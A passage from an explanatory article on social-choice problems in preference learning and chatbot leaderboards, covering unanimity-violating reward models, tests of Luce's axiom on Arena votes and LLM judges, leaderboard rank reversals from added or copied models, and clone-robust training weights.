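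Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen with a wide class of convex loss functions, including the one the Bradley–Terry model uses. They also consider penalizing the reward model only when it disagrees with the majority on a pair. The trained model then agrees with the majority on every pair if any weighted sum can. Otherwise, it must disagree with at least one majority, and a rule that uses only the direction of each majority treats a 51% preference the same as a unanimous one. Ge and colleagues prove that every such rule can overturn a unanimous preference.

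Their own remedy replaces loss minimization with a ranking based on Copeland scores. A response's Copeland score is the number of other responses it beats by a majority. The method fills the ranking from the top down, never contradicting a unanimous preference. At each position, it places the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some weighted sum could put there. Where possible, the resulting ranking also agrees with the majority on every pair. But because a Copeland score depends on which other responses are included, adding a response can still change the order of the others when majorities cycle.

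### Enforcing unanimity during training

Two papers from late 2026 look for solutions that fit more easily into ordinary training. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters, because thousands of annotators will seldom be unanimous. The reversal then means that a response could be less helpful and more toxic than another and still earn a higher reward, which is harder to dismiss as a rare event.

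They explain the reversal by comparing the reward model's weights to a limited budget. When voters disagree about a pair, training penalizes a large gap between the two rewards whichever response it favors, so disagreement keeps the weights small. Common comparisons and comparisons between very different responses have the most influence on how training divides this budget among the features. An explicit limit on the size of the weights can cause the same failure even when there is only one voter and therefore no disagreement.

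A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can still arise when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and limits on its weights. Their counterexamples need more responses as the model becomes more flexible (eight for a quadratic reward), so the proofs don't show that a large reward model would fail on a typical dataset.

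Changing the comparisons works better, at least in theory. If the differences between paired responses are all the same size and point evenly in every direction of the feature space, then under assumptions that look fairly mild, a weighted-sum reward ranks one response above another whenever everyone prefers it. This holds even for responses outside the training data, though the reward can still go against a majority. Sampled responses tend to resemble one another in some ways and vary in others, so a developer would have to select or reweight pairs to come close to such evenly spread differences.

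Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, leave the comparisons unchanged and adjust the rewards instead. They add a separate correction to each response's reward and look for the smallest total correction that makes the rewards respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as any cycles allow. In the six-response example, raising the revised answer's reward by slightly more than 0.02 would be enough. They also note that the proof by Ge and colleagues contains an incorrect set of weights, which doesn't affect its conclusion.

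Such corrections exist only for responses in the training data, so they can't help the reward model score a new one. The researchers so developed a second version that also penalizes the weighted sum for each required preference it gets wrong without its corrections. On a real dataset that records each annotator's choices, the resulting weighted sum violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit did, so most of the violations remained.

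## Do judgments of chatbot answers depend on what else is compared?

A reward model can reverse its ranking of two responses even if nobody's judgment of them changes. If adding a third response also changes people's judgments of the first two, a better training loss can't fully fix the problem. Shoppers' choices between two products sometimes change when a third is added. The evidence about chatbot answers is newer, and most of it comes from people who saw only two answers at a time.

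### What votes on two answers can test

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors send a prompt to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn these votes into a leaderboard with one score per language model. Under Bradley–Terry, log-odds must add along any chain of language models, so if A beats B with odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, then A must beat C with odds of 6 to 1.

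Luce's axiom also requires the odds between A and B to stay the same when C is added to the menu. Arena voters never see three answers together, so their votes can't test this directly. If the chain broke, the axiom would have to fail on a menu of all three, but we still wouldn't know which answer would lose votes there. The axiom could also fail even if the chain held.

### Votes between related models

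Near-copies are the likeliest place for the chain to break, because a nested logit predicts more lopsided results between options in the same nest. Bakshi and colleagues tested this by adding a multiplier, *k*, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that *i* beats *j* = *k* × (*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ).

They set *k* to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for three kinds of related models, which they labeled before looking at any votes. A *k* of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%.

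| Relation | Example | Pairs, 2023–24 | *k*, 2023–24 (95% interval) | *k*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | GPT-4 from March and June 2023 | 17 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | Llama 3 8B and 70B | 49 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.15 |
| Generations from one lab | Llama 2 and Llama 3 | 119 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.17 |

The main data set has 1.8 million votes on 129 models. In one case, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 non-tied votes between them, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. For unrelated models, direct results matched those implied by shared opponents almost exactly.

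One explanation is that two related models share much of the random variation in how voters judge them. Someone who likes one version more than most people do probably likes the other more too, and that shared liking cancels out when they compare the two. If *ρ* is the correlation between related models and *ρ*₀ the correlation between unrelated ones, then *k* is roughly √((1 − *ρ*₀)/(1 − *ρ*)). If *ρ*₀ is zero, a *k* of 1.37 implies that *ρ* is 0.47. Arena votes can't show whether this correlation comes from differences between voters or from the way each voter compares two similar answers.

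The result for versions depends partly on how one treats ties. Voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions, compared with 35% between unrelated models. Including ties in the statistical model lowers the multiplier for versions from 1.37 to 1.21, while the multipliers for sizes and labs barely change. Launch dates don't seem to explain the pattern, because unrelated models that joined the site within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99.

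The 2025 data cover 53 newer models but contain only 135,634 votes. The three multipliers together differ clearly from 1, though each is uncertain on its own. In these votes, the similarity in wording between two models' answers predicts the effect so well that knowing the models' family adds little. In the 2024 votes, family still helps predict the effect after accounting for wording.

Correcting for all this barely changes the leaderboard. The average model moves by 2.2 Elo points and no model moves by more than 8, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. The correction matters more to a lab that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one. Bakshi and colleagues' simulations suggest that about 260 direct votes would be enough to estimate that win rate to within 3 percentage points. An estimate based on votes against other models would stay about 2.5 points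 off, however many votes the lab collected.

### Adding a third answer

Bakshi and colleagues tested Luce's axiom using language models as judges, since they could control what those judges saw. Eight models answered 200 prompts from Arena. The eight included four pairs of siblings, two differing in version and two in size. Four judges from different labs (DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5) made 138,400 judgments, each time picking the best answer from a menu of two or three.

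The key comparison uses two menus. The first contains answers from a model, its sibling and an outsider. The second replaces the sibling's answer with one from an unrelated model of similar strength. Under Luce's axiom, the odds of choosing the outsider's answer over the first model's should be the same on both menus. If the sibling takes votes mostly from the first model, those odds should be higher on the first menu.

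When Bakshi and colleagues pooled the choices over all prompts, the outsider's log-odds were 0.10 higher (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). This effect is small compared with the shift of ln 2, or about 0.69, that would occur if the three answers were equally popular and the judges treated siblings like the red and blue buses.

Making the replacement about as strong as the sibling guards against position bias. A judge that sometimes picks a position regardless of content pulls every answer's share of picks toward one third, and this pull would differ between the menus if the replacement were much weaker than the sibling. Showing the answers in every position equally often doesn't solve this. In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with pairs. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, a statistical model that ignores position estimates the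 judge's sensitivity to quality at about 36% of its true value, even when the judge sees every pair in both orders.

### Why pooling prompts matters

The pooled shift can appear even if the judges obey Luce's axiom on every prompt. Suppose one prompt asks for code and another asks for a poem. On the code prompt, each sibling is four times as popular as the outsider, and the unrelated model is twice as popular as the outsider. On the poem prompt, the outsider is four times as popular as each sibling, and the unrelated model is twice as popular as each sibling.

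| Third answer | Code: outsider / first sibling | Poem: outsider / first sibling | Pooled: outsider / first sibling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model | 14% / 57% | 57% / 14% | 36% / 36% |
| Second sibling | 11% / 44% | 67% / 17% | 39% / 31% |

Changing the third answer leaves the odds at 1 to 4 for code and 4 to 1 for the poem, but the pooled odds rise from even to 14 to 11. This happens because the second sibling takes the most votes on the prompt where both siblings do best. The model is the same mixed logit as before, with prompts in place of commuters.

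A leaderboard that gives each model one score can't represent this pattern. A reward model can, because it scores each answer to a particular prompt, so it can give the siblings high scores for code and low scores for poems. The pattern gives reason to doubt the formula behind the reward model only if the third answer changes the odds between the other two on the same prompt.

Within prompts, the average shift was 0.03, with an interval of −0.03 to 0.09. GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 each showed a shift of 0.12, with intervals above zero. The estimates for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5 were slightly negative, and their intervals included zero. Some judges may show a small effect within a prompt, but the experiment doesn't establish one in general.

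Reward models could still have this problem. Each judge in this test was a single language model answering repeatedly, whereas a reward model usually learns from many annotators, who may disagree about the same prompt. If people who like one near-copy also tend to like the other, their combined choices can violate Luce's axiom within a prompt, as with "cat" and "feline". Training data also often pairs two samples from one policy, which are probably more alike than answers from two versions of a model.

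### Evidence from people

Bakshi and colleagues looked for the same effects in three sets of human judgments. PRISM comes closest to testing whether the other answers on offer affect people's choices, because its 1,396 participants each wrote prompts and rated up to four answers on one screen, from models drawn at random. Ratings of two versions of the same model had a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. But participants' choices gave only weak evidence that a version took votes mainly from the other version. The shift in log-odds was 0.17 (interval −0.06 to 0.39). The shift was clear for only one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, where it was 0.40.

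MultiPref paired six models at random, which avoids one weakness of Arena. Its multipliers were 1.47 for sizes and 1.11 for models from one lab, but both intervals include 1, and the 1.47 comes from a single pair of models. Annotators saw only two answers at a time, so we can't use these data to test the effect of a third answer.

The third set is the most relevant to reward models. It contains 177,467 comparisons of summaries, some between two samples from the same policy. The multiplier for those pairs was 1.17, with an interval of 1.08 to 1.24. But it was only 1.02 in the part of the data that the original researchers used for training. Among summaries written by models, people also judged more similar pairs less decisively, the opposite of the Arena pattern. Bakshi and colleagues therefore consider the question unresolved.

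No published experiment appears to have tested whether adding a third chatbot answer changes how people choose between the same two. PRISM varied the sets of answers people compared, but each set had its own prompt and newly generated answers. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap and would show directly whether annotators' preferences depend on which other answers they see.

### Do decoys influence language-model judges?

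Direct tests of the attraction effect in language models have used options much simpler than chatbot answers. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) had GPT models choose between two job candidates described by two qualifications. Adding a third candidate who was clearly worse than only one of them, the target, made the models choose the target more often. A new candidate with the most balanced qualifications, however, took many choices from the target, which resembles a compromise effect. These models are now old, and the attraction effect in people is most reliable when options are described by numerical attributes, as they were here.

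Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, found similarity effects but no attraction effect in Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a list of labels, such as possible reasons for a message to a bank. They compared the odds of the correct label against its strongest rival before and after adding a third label. Adding a label similar to the rival raised the correct label's log-odds by 0.10, because the new label drew probability from the rival. An attraction effect would have lowered those log-odds. This wasn't a classic decoy test, though, because the added labels were similar to the rival but not clearly worse.

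Rajput and colleagues also added a paraphrase of the rival label, which played the role of the red bus. The correct label's average probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, while Luce's axiom predicts a fall to about 0.49. The paraphrase received about a third of the two rival labels' combined probability, rather than half. Adding an off-topic label changed the odds by more than they varied between repeated runs, even though that label received almost no probability.

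Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of whether changing the list affects judgments of full chatbot answers, in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They asked two Llama 3 models to rank answers A, B and C, then replaced C with D. The order of A and B reversed in 7.1% of cases for the larger model and 10.5% for the smaller one when the third answer was listed last, and in 13.5% and 17.0% when it was listed first. Some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, because they don't report how often the models reversed themselves on an unchanged list. They also didn't choose C and D to be decoys or compromises, so the decoy and compromise effects remain untested for full answers.

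### Judging answers one at a time

A developer can prevent other answers from influencing a judge by showing it one answer at a time. Tripathi and colleagues found that this also made judgments less sensitive to wording. They rewrote the losing answer in a pair to sound more assertive, more complex or more flattering, without changing its facts. This reversed about 35% of judgments when the judge compared the answers directly, but only 9% when it scored them separately.

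But scoring answers separately can miss real differences between them. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined 3,662 pairs that GPT-5 had scored equally although one answer was better by a reference standard. When GPT-5 compared the answers directly, it chose a winner in 97.9% of cases, with an accuracy of 78.5%. *MENLO* (2025), a study of how natural answers sound in 47 languages, also found that judges' preferences were up to 18 percentage points more accurate when they scored two answers side by side. For Jev, asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label removed the effect of the other labels but gave the right answer 8.7 points less often.

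Direct comparison may magnify small differences, whether or not they matter, which would explain these results. Tripathi and colleagues also tested answers designed to follow the instructions equally well, so a tie was correct. Every judge produced a tie more than 84% of the time when scoring the answers separately, but less than 8% of the time when comparing them directly. Direct comparison is therefore more useful when close answers differ in quality, and riskier when they differ mainly in tone.

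Scores and direct comparisons also often disagree. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that they conflicted in 23.3% of pairs with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, counting cases where only one method gave a tie. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5's scores and comparisons agreed 78% of the time when the answers came from models of very different ability, but 42% of the time when all the answers came from one model, as they often do in training.

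In some tasks, the right choice depends on the other options. *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026) gives the example of picking the median. From 2, 5 and 8, the right choice is 5, but from 2, 5 and 1, it is 2. No method that scores each number separately can get both right. Picking the most typical of several drafts would be similar, but whether an answer is accurate or helpful usually doesn't depend on the other drafts.

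### Judges with cyclic preferences

A single judge can also contradict itself by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which creates the same difficulty as when Ana, Bob and Carla vote together.

Published rates of intransitive judgments vary with the judge and the definition. Tripathi and colleagues found that their judges preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 7.6% to 10.8% of cases. Wang and colleagues report violations in 15.2% of small sets of answers, but most involved ties. For example, a judge might call A equal to B and B equal to C, but prefer A to C. Using the judge's probabilities for each verdict to break ties reduced the rate to 4.4%. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4 Turbo generally contradicted itself more often when the models it compared were closer in ability.

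Much of what looks like cycling is position bias. Feng and colleagues gave 13 judges six answers to each of 650 questions, showed them every pair in both orders, and counted how many of the 30 verdicts per question would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. When one model had written all the answers, the count averaged 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge. Gemini also gave conflicting verdicts on 25% of the 15 pairs when the order changed. Each conflict requires at least one change, so these conflicts account for at least 3.75 of the 4.1.

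Feng and colleagues think judges also change their criteria from pair to pair. When a judge wrote one set of criteria per question and used it for every pair, conflicts between orders fell by 16% and the number of changes needed fell by 11%. People weren't much more consistent. Among 20 graduate students, verdicts on the two orders conflicted for 33% of the harder pairs. This figure includes disagreement between people, because different students judged each order.

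Some contradictions remain after accounting for position and chance. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model has one underlying ranking plus independent noise, and it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the prompt wording and option order stayed the same. In one full cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

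Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it draws one of several consistent rankings each time it answers. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. If so, using a single language model as the judge doesn't avoid the problems of combining different voters' preferences, because its repeated verdicts already combine several rankings. But this can't be the whole explanation, because on three of the four tasks, Gemma 3 12B's choices broke the rule even though the method found only one ranking.

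## Do leaderboards change order when models are added or removed?

Adding a new chatbot to a leaderboard sometimes reorders the older ones, even though none of them has changed. This can happen because the scoring formula rates each model by its results against every other model on the board. It can also happen by chance, because the scores are based on a limited number of votes. More votes would reduce the effect of chance, but the scores would still depend on which other models are on the board.

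Most of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann et al., 2026) reports that the site still fits a Bradley–Terry model to its votes and treats each chatbot as unchanging. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same order as the Borda count if every pair of chatbots meets equally often. Arena shows some pairs more often than others, but *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia et al., 2026) describes a correction that gives a vote more weight the less likely the site was to show that pair.

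Accounts conflict on whether Arena lets models with close scores tie. In March, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that Arena doesn't allow tied ranks. In June, Haghtalab and colleagues wrote that models tie when the confidence intervals around their scores overlap. If models do tie this way, many small changes in the order of scores would never change the displayed ranks.

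### Taking models out of the count

Fleisig and colleagues studied about 100,000 public Arena votes on 55 models. They removed one family of models at a time, such as all the Claude models, and refitted the scores. They then compared each remaining model's place with its place in the original ranking, not counting the removed family. Any difference meant that a rank reversal had occurred. Including the family that most helped or most hurt a model's rank moved that model by one to four places.

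The Claude family most often had the largest effect on a model's rank, pushing 12 models down and 10 up by more than any other family did. Some models ranked higher because of others in their own family. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet rose two places when other Claude models were included, much as the padded answer helped the balanced one.

Single models can have this effect too. 42% of the models ranked at least one place higher because some other model was present. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the strongest effect, lifted only six models, by one to three places.

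Removing a model also deletes every vote it took part in, about 14,000 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and losing that many votes can change the order by chance. Fleisig and colleagues therefore also deleted the same number of votes at random, five times for each model they removed. For 38% of the models, there was at least one other model whose inclusion or removal produced a larger lift than the random deletions did. This is a fairly lenient test, because each model had 54 others that might lift it, and a few of those would probably produce a larger lift than five random deletions by chance. Among the families, the lifts from ChatGPT, Llama and Command R were larger than random deletions could produce.

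### Adding copies of a model

Adding a model can raise one existing model's average win rate relative to another's, which can reverse their order. Suppose a target model wins 55% of its votes on average against 50 opponents, while a rival wins 57%. Someone then adds ten copies of a model that loses to the target 60% of the time but beats the rival just as often. The target's average rises to 55.8%, and the rival's falls to 54.2%.

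To see how large this effect could be, Fleisig and colleagues looked for the model whose copies would raise each target's rank the most, then added ten copies of it. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th. Most gains were between one and seven places, and the average was 2.74. Targets just below a group of models with similar scores gained the most, because a small rise in score moved them past several models.

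The 15-place figure probably overstates the effect of a real submission. Each copy came with the original model's recorded votes, so any luck in those votes counted again with every copy, whereas a real copy would collect new votes. Ten copies would also be a much smaller share of the roughly 300 models now on Arena. However, the lifts didn't shrink when Fleisig and colleagues doubled the number of votes, though they did this by resampling existing votes.

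They also tested a remedy based on a variant of the Borda count that gives 1/*r* points to the option in place *r* on a voter's list. Under this variant, moving up from second to first is worth far more than moving up from 40th to 39th. Their version first ranks the models by head-to-head win rate, then multiplies each win by a weight that depends on the winner's rank:

weight = (1 − β) + β/*r*.

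When β is 0, every win counts equally. When β is 0.75, a win by the top model counts fully, and a win by the tenth-ranked model counts about a third as much.

| β | Largest lift from ten copies | Average lift | Agreement with the usual ranking (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.63 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | 0.852 |

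Fleisig and colleagues prefer a β of 0.75, which cuts the largest lift from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the average lift. It also changes the ranking when nobody has added a copy, with about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models switching order (τ = 0.946). A β of 0.5 seems a reasonable alternative, since it lowers both the largest and the average lift and switches about half as many pairs. Neither setting removes the dependence on other models, partly because the weights depend on each model's rank.

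The Pacific island countries of Kiribati and Nauru allow a rough comparison of the two versions. Kiribati uses the ordinary Borda count in some elections, and researchers have documented people there nominating extra candidates to help a favorite. Nauru uses the 1/*r* version, and people try the same tactics there with much less success, according to studies that Fleisig and colleagues cite.

### How few votes separate the leaders

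When the top models on a leaderboard are almost tied, a change in their order may be weak evidence about the models. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough. In both votes, one of the two leading versions of GPT-4 had lost to a much lower-ranked model.

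This is a worst case because the researchers chose which votes to delete. When they deleted 1% of the votes (about 575) at random, the same model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials. When they deleted 0.1% at random, it stayed on top in 97% of trials.

Removing close rivals made the ranking harder to overturn. With every vote involving the second-place model removed, unseating the leader required deleting 38 of the remaining votes. With the models in second to fifth place all removed, it required deleting 63. That is still only about 0.1% of the original votes, so the near-tie at the top explains only some of the ranking's fragility.

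This isn't peculiar to chatbots. With the same method, deleting 17 of 109,892 basketball games was enough to change which NBA team had the highest Bradley–Terry score. The most stable chatbot ranking came from MT-Bench, in which mostly expert judges compared answers to 80 carefully designed questions. Changing its leader required deleting 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that better questions and more skilled judges may explain the difference, but MT-Bench also compared only six models, which may have been further apart.

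Adding a model can easily reverse a lead this small. Hays and colleagues report that a typical pair of models on Arena has tens to hundreds of votes, so the votes comparing the new model with the top two could determine which of those two ranks first.

### Copies as extra draws

Two identical models will usually get different scores, because different people vote on them. In March 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues submitted two copies of the same small model to Chatbot Arena without saying they were identical (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025). The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising.

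A company that cares only about its best placing can exploit luck in the rankings by submitting the same model several times. Suppose ten companies each enter one equally good model, so each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one company enters ten copies instead, it has 10 of the 19 entries and its chance rises to about 53%.

Submitting an extra copy of a model can help its producer even if the Bradley–Terry model describes voters perfectly. Hays and colleagues prove that the copy helps if the model has a real but uncertain chance of topping a board its producer cares about. The copy also gives every other model a new opponent, which could help or hurt the producer. The proof therefore requires enough models and enough votes per pair to make this side effect smaller than the benefit of another chance at the top.

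To estimate the gains, they treated Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026 as each model's true quality and simulated new votes. On the boards for coding, expert questions and multi-turn conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, submitting a second copy raised some models by about eight places on average. Gains were much smaller on the general text board, which has more votes per pair. The very best and very worst models gained little on any board, perhaps because fewer models have scores close to theirs.

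Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each producer ranks its own models before seeing the results. A model's final score is then the lowest of its own fitted score and the fitted scores of the models its producer ranked above it, so it can't score higher than any of them.

The two identical copies show why this works. If their producer had ranked the copy that scored 1052 first, the other copy's score would have dropped from 1069 to 1052, leaving the producer with a best score of 1052. With the luckier copy ranked first, the producer's best score would have been 1069. In both cases the producer's best score is the score of the copy it ranked first, so the second copy doesn't give it another chance at a high score.

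With enough models and enough votes per pair, the remedy formally guarantees that a producer can gain almost nothing compared with submitting each distinct model once, whatever rankings the producers submit. In the simulations, extra copies gained nothing on average, although some models still rose by up to two places because the copy changed which opponents everyone faced. If the producers rank their models correctly, the remedy also never increases the largest error in the scores.

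But producers may not always rank their models honestly. A company with a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open one might rank the open one first, so that an unluckily low score for the closed model couldn't lower the open one's position on a leaderboard for open models. Hays and colleagues therefore suggest a version that ignores the producer's ranking when two models' confidence intervals don't overlap. The current version also doesn't prevent a company from submitting copies of a model one after another and ranking each new copy first until one scores well.

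The guarantee also assumes that one set of Bradley–Terry scores describes every voter. It therefore covers reversals caused by chance, but not those that remain after unlimited votes when voters disagree.

### The dispute over private testing

Singh and colleagues also accused Chatbot Arena of letting a few companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

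The highest of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. The paper's simulated estimates of the benefit are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. In a real test, two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, but some of that gap may reflect a difference in quality.

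Arena published a response, and Fleisig and colleagues say the extent of the problem is debated. It depends largely on which votes count toward the public score. Hays and colleagues point out that luck in private testing gives a company no advantage if the public score uses only votes collected after release. The company could still use the tests to find its best version, but then the higher score would reflect a better model.

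Singh and colleagues' criticism of how Arena retires models is more directly relevant to rank reversal. They found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in votes, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's old results still affect the scores of the models it faced.

Removing a model can distort the ranking if the prompts change over time. The share of Chatbot Arena prompts in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, with the second kind becoming more common halfway through. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind of task but only 20% on the second. When they removed D halfway through, B's rating included its early wins over D but not the later losses it would have had. The remaining models finished in a different order than when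 D stayed. The researchers chose these win rates to illustrate the problem, so the simulation doesn't show how much removing models has changed Arena's real rankings.

### Benchmarks that combine several tasks

Leaderboards without human voters can have the same problem. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats each task in a benchmark as a voter and each model as a candidate. Some benchmarks average the models' scores across tasks. Others rank the models on each task and combine the rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies to them.

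As with annotators, adding a third model can reverse the order of two others under the average win rate only if the tasks rank those two differently. A benchmark would hardly need more than one task if they all ranked models the same way, so benchmarks that benefit from having several tasks are also vulnerable to these reversals.

In seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings, Zhang and Hardt found that the more the order of the models differed between tasks, the more the overall ranking shifted in response to changes that shouldn't matter. Two examples of these changes in the accompanying software, Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), are adding weak models and making irrelevant changes to how a task measures performance. The overall result therefore doesn't come only from adding models.

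Companies can also use the average win rate to help a particular model. Huang and colleagues cite work by Yotam Perlitz and colleagues showing that adding many slightly weaker models can raise a model's rank.

### When voters want different things

Copies can also crowd out models that a large minority prefers. Haghtalab and colleagues imagine six models, *a* to *f*. In one population, 60% of users rank them in alphabetical order and 40% rank them in reverse. In another, users have more varied tastes, but the votes between any two models split the same way as in the first. A Bradley–Terry leaderboard therefore ranks the models *a* to *f* in both cases.

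The top three serve the second population well, because they include everyone's favorite. In the first population, the top three are the three models that 40% of users like least. Adding two copies of *a* would make this worse, because *a* and its copies would fill all three top places.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a condition called local stability to protect such minorities. The top *k* models are locally stable if no more than 1/*k* of users prefer any one model outside the group to every model in it. In the first population, 40% of users, more than a third, prefer *f* to all of the top three. A stable ranking would therefore have to place *f* in the top three, however many copies of *a* were added. The condition doesn't prevent every rank reversal, but it limits how far adding similar models can push down a minority's favorite.

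They tested the condition in a simulation based on Arena data, with 20 models and 20 groups of users who differed in the kinds of prompts they wrote. The Bradley–Terry ranking failed the condition for the top four and top five when users within a group had very similar tastes, but met it for top lists of every length when tastes within each group varied widely. Their two ranking methods met it in every case.

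The theoretical guarantee for these methods is much weaker. For a full ranking, it allows the share of dissatisfied users to be about 64 times the 1/*k* limit, so it doesn't constrain the first 64 places. The methods also need several comparisons from the same user, and they choose which models to show next based on earlier answers. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that a platform may struggle to get repeated comparisons from one person even when it collects many overall.

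## Can training discount near-duplicate responses?

A leaderboard can ask companies to rank their own entries, which removes most of the benefit of submitting copies. Near-copies in preference data usually come from a language model's random sampling, so there is no producer who can rank them. A developer can instead make training treat a cluster of similar responses roughly as one response. This works if annotators value the similar responses almost equally. It doesn't reliably fix the padded-answer example, where all five annotators think the padded answer is worse than the one it copies.

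### What robustness requires

Procaccia and colleagues represent each response as a point in a space of features, where similar responses lie close together. For text, the point could be an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. A training method is robust to approximate clones if adding a response very close to an existing one barely changes the learned scores. Formally, for every menu and every tolerance δ > 0, there must be a distance ε > 0 such that if someone adds a response *x*′ within ε of a response *x* on the menu, no existing score changes by more than δ, and *x* and *x*′ get scores within δ of each other.

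The definition assumes that the recorded win rates match those of the whole population. With less data, votes on a near-copy can add useful information, so the scores should be allowed to change. The condition applies to every score, whereas Tideman's independence of clones applies only to the choice of winner.

The standard regularized fit, the Bradley–Terry fit with a small penalty on large scores, fails this test even when the new response is an exact copy. The proof uses three options and three groups of annotators. Procaccia and colleagues later reuse the same pattern of tastes in an experiment on descriptions of Paris, where the options are romance, art and food. Forty percent of annotators rank them romance, art, food; 30% rank them food, romance, art; and 30% art, food, romance. In the proof, annotators choose their favorite over their second choice 91% of the time and choose the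 other by mistake the rest of the time.

| Option | Average win rate | With a copy of food | With the copy, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Art | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Food | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

These averages count each option as winning half the time against itself. Romance leads at first, but adding a copy of food puts art ahead. Art beats food 64% of the time and romance beats it only 45% of the time, so counting food twice favors art. The standard fit ranks options by average win rate, so its scores also put art ahead of romance once food is copied.

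A developer can merge exact copies before training, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that responses that give the same answer in slightly different words are harder to handle.

### Weighting responses by the space around them

Procaccia and colleagues' remedy has three steps. The developer first chooses a region of the feature space to represent all possible responses. Each response on the menu then gets a weight *w* equal to the share of that region that lies closer to it than to any other response on the menu. Finally, training multiplies the penalty for each comparison by the weights of both responses. If *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of annotators who prefer *a* to *b*, the new loss is

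*L* = −Σ *w*(*a*) *w*(*b*) *p*(*a*, *b*) ln σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) + (λ/2) Σ *w*(*a*) *r*(*a*)².

The first sum covers every pair in both orders, and the second is the penalty on large scores, whose strength is λ.

Their illustration places responses at three corners of a square with sides of length 1. Adding a near-copy of the response at (1, 1) changes the weights as follows.

| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
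|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | – | 0.395 |

The corner and its near-copy now have a combined weight of 0.42, not much more than the corner's original 0.375. The closer the copy is to the corner, the closer their combined weight is to 0.375. If annotators also make almost the same choices when comparing either one with a third response, the copy adds almost nothing to the loss, so the scores barely change.

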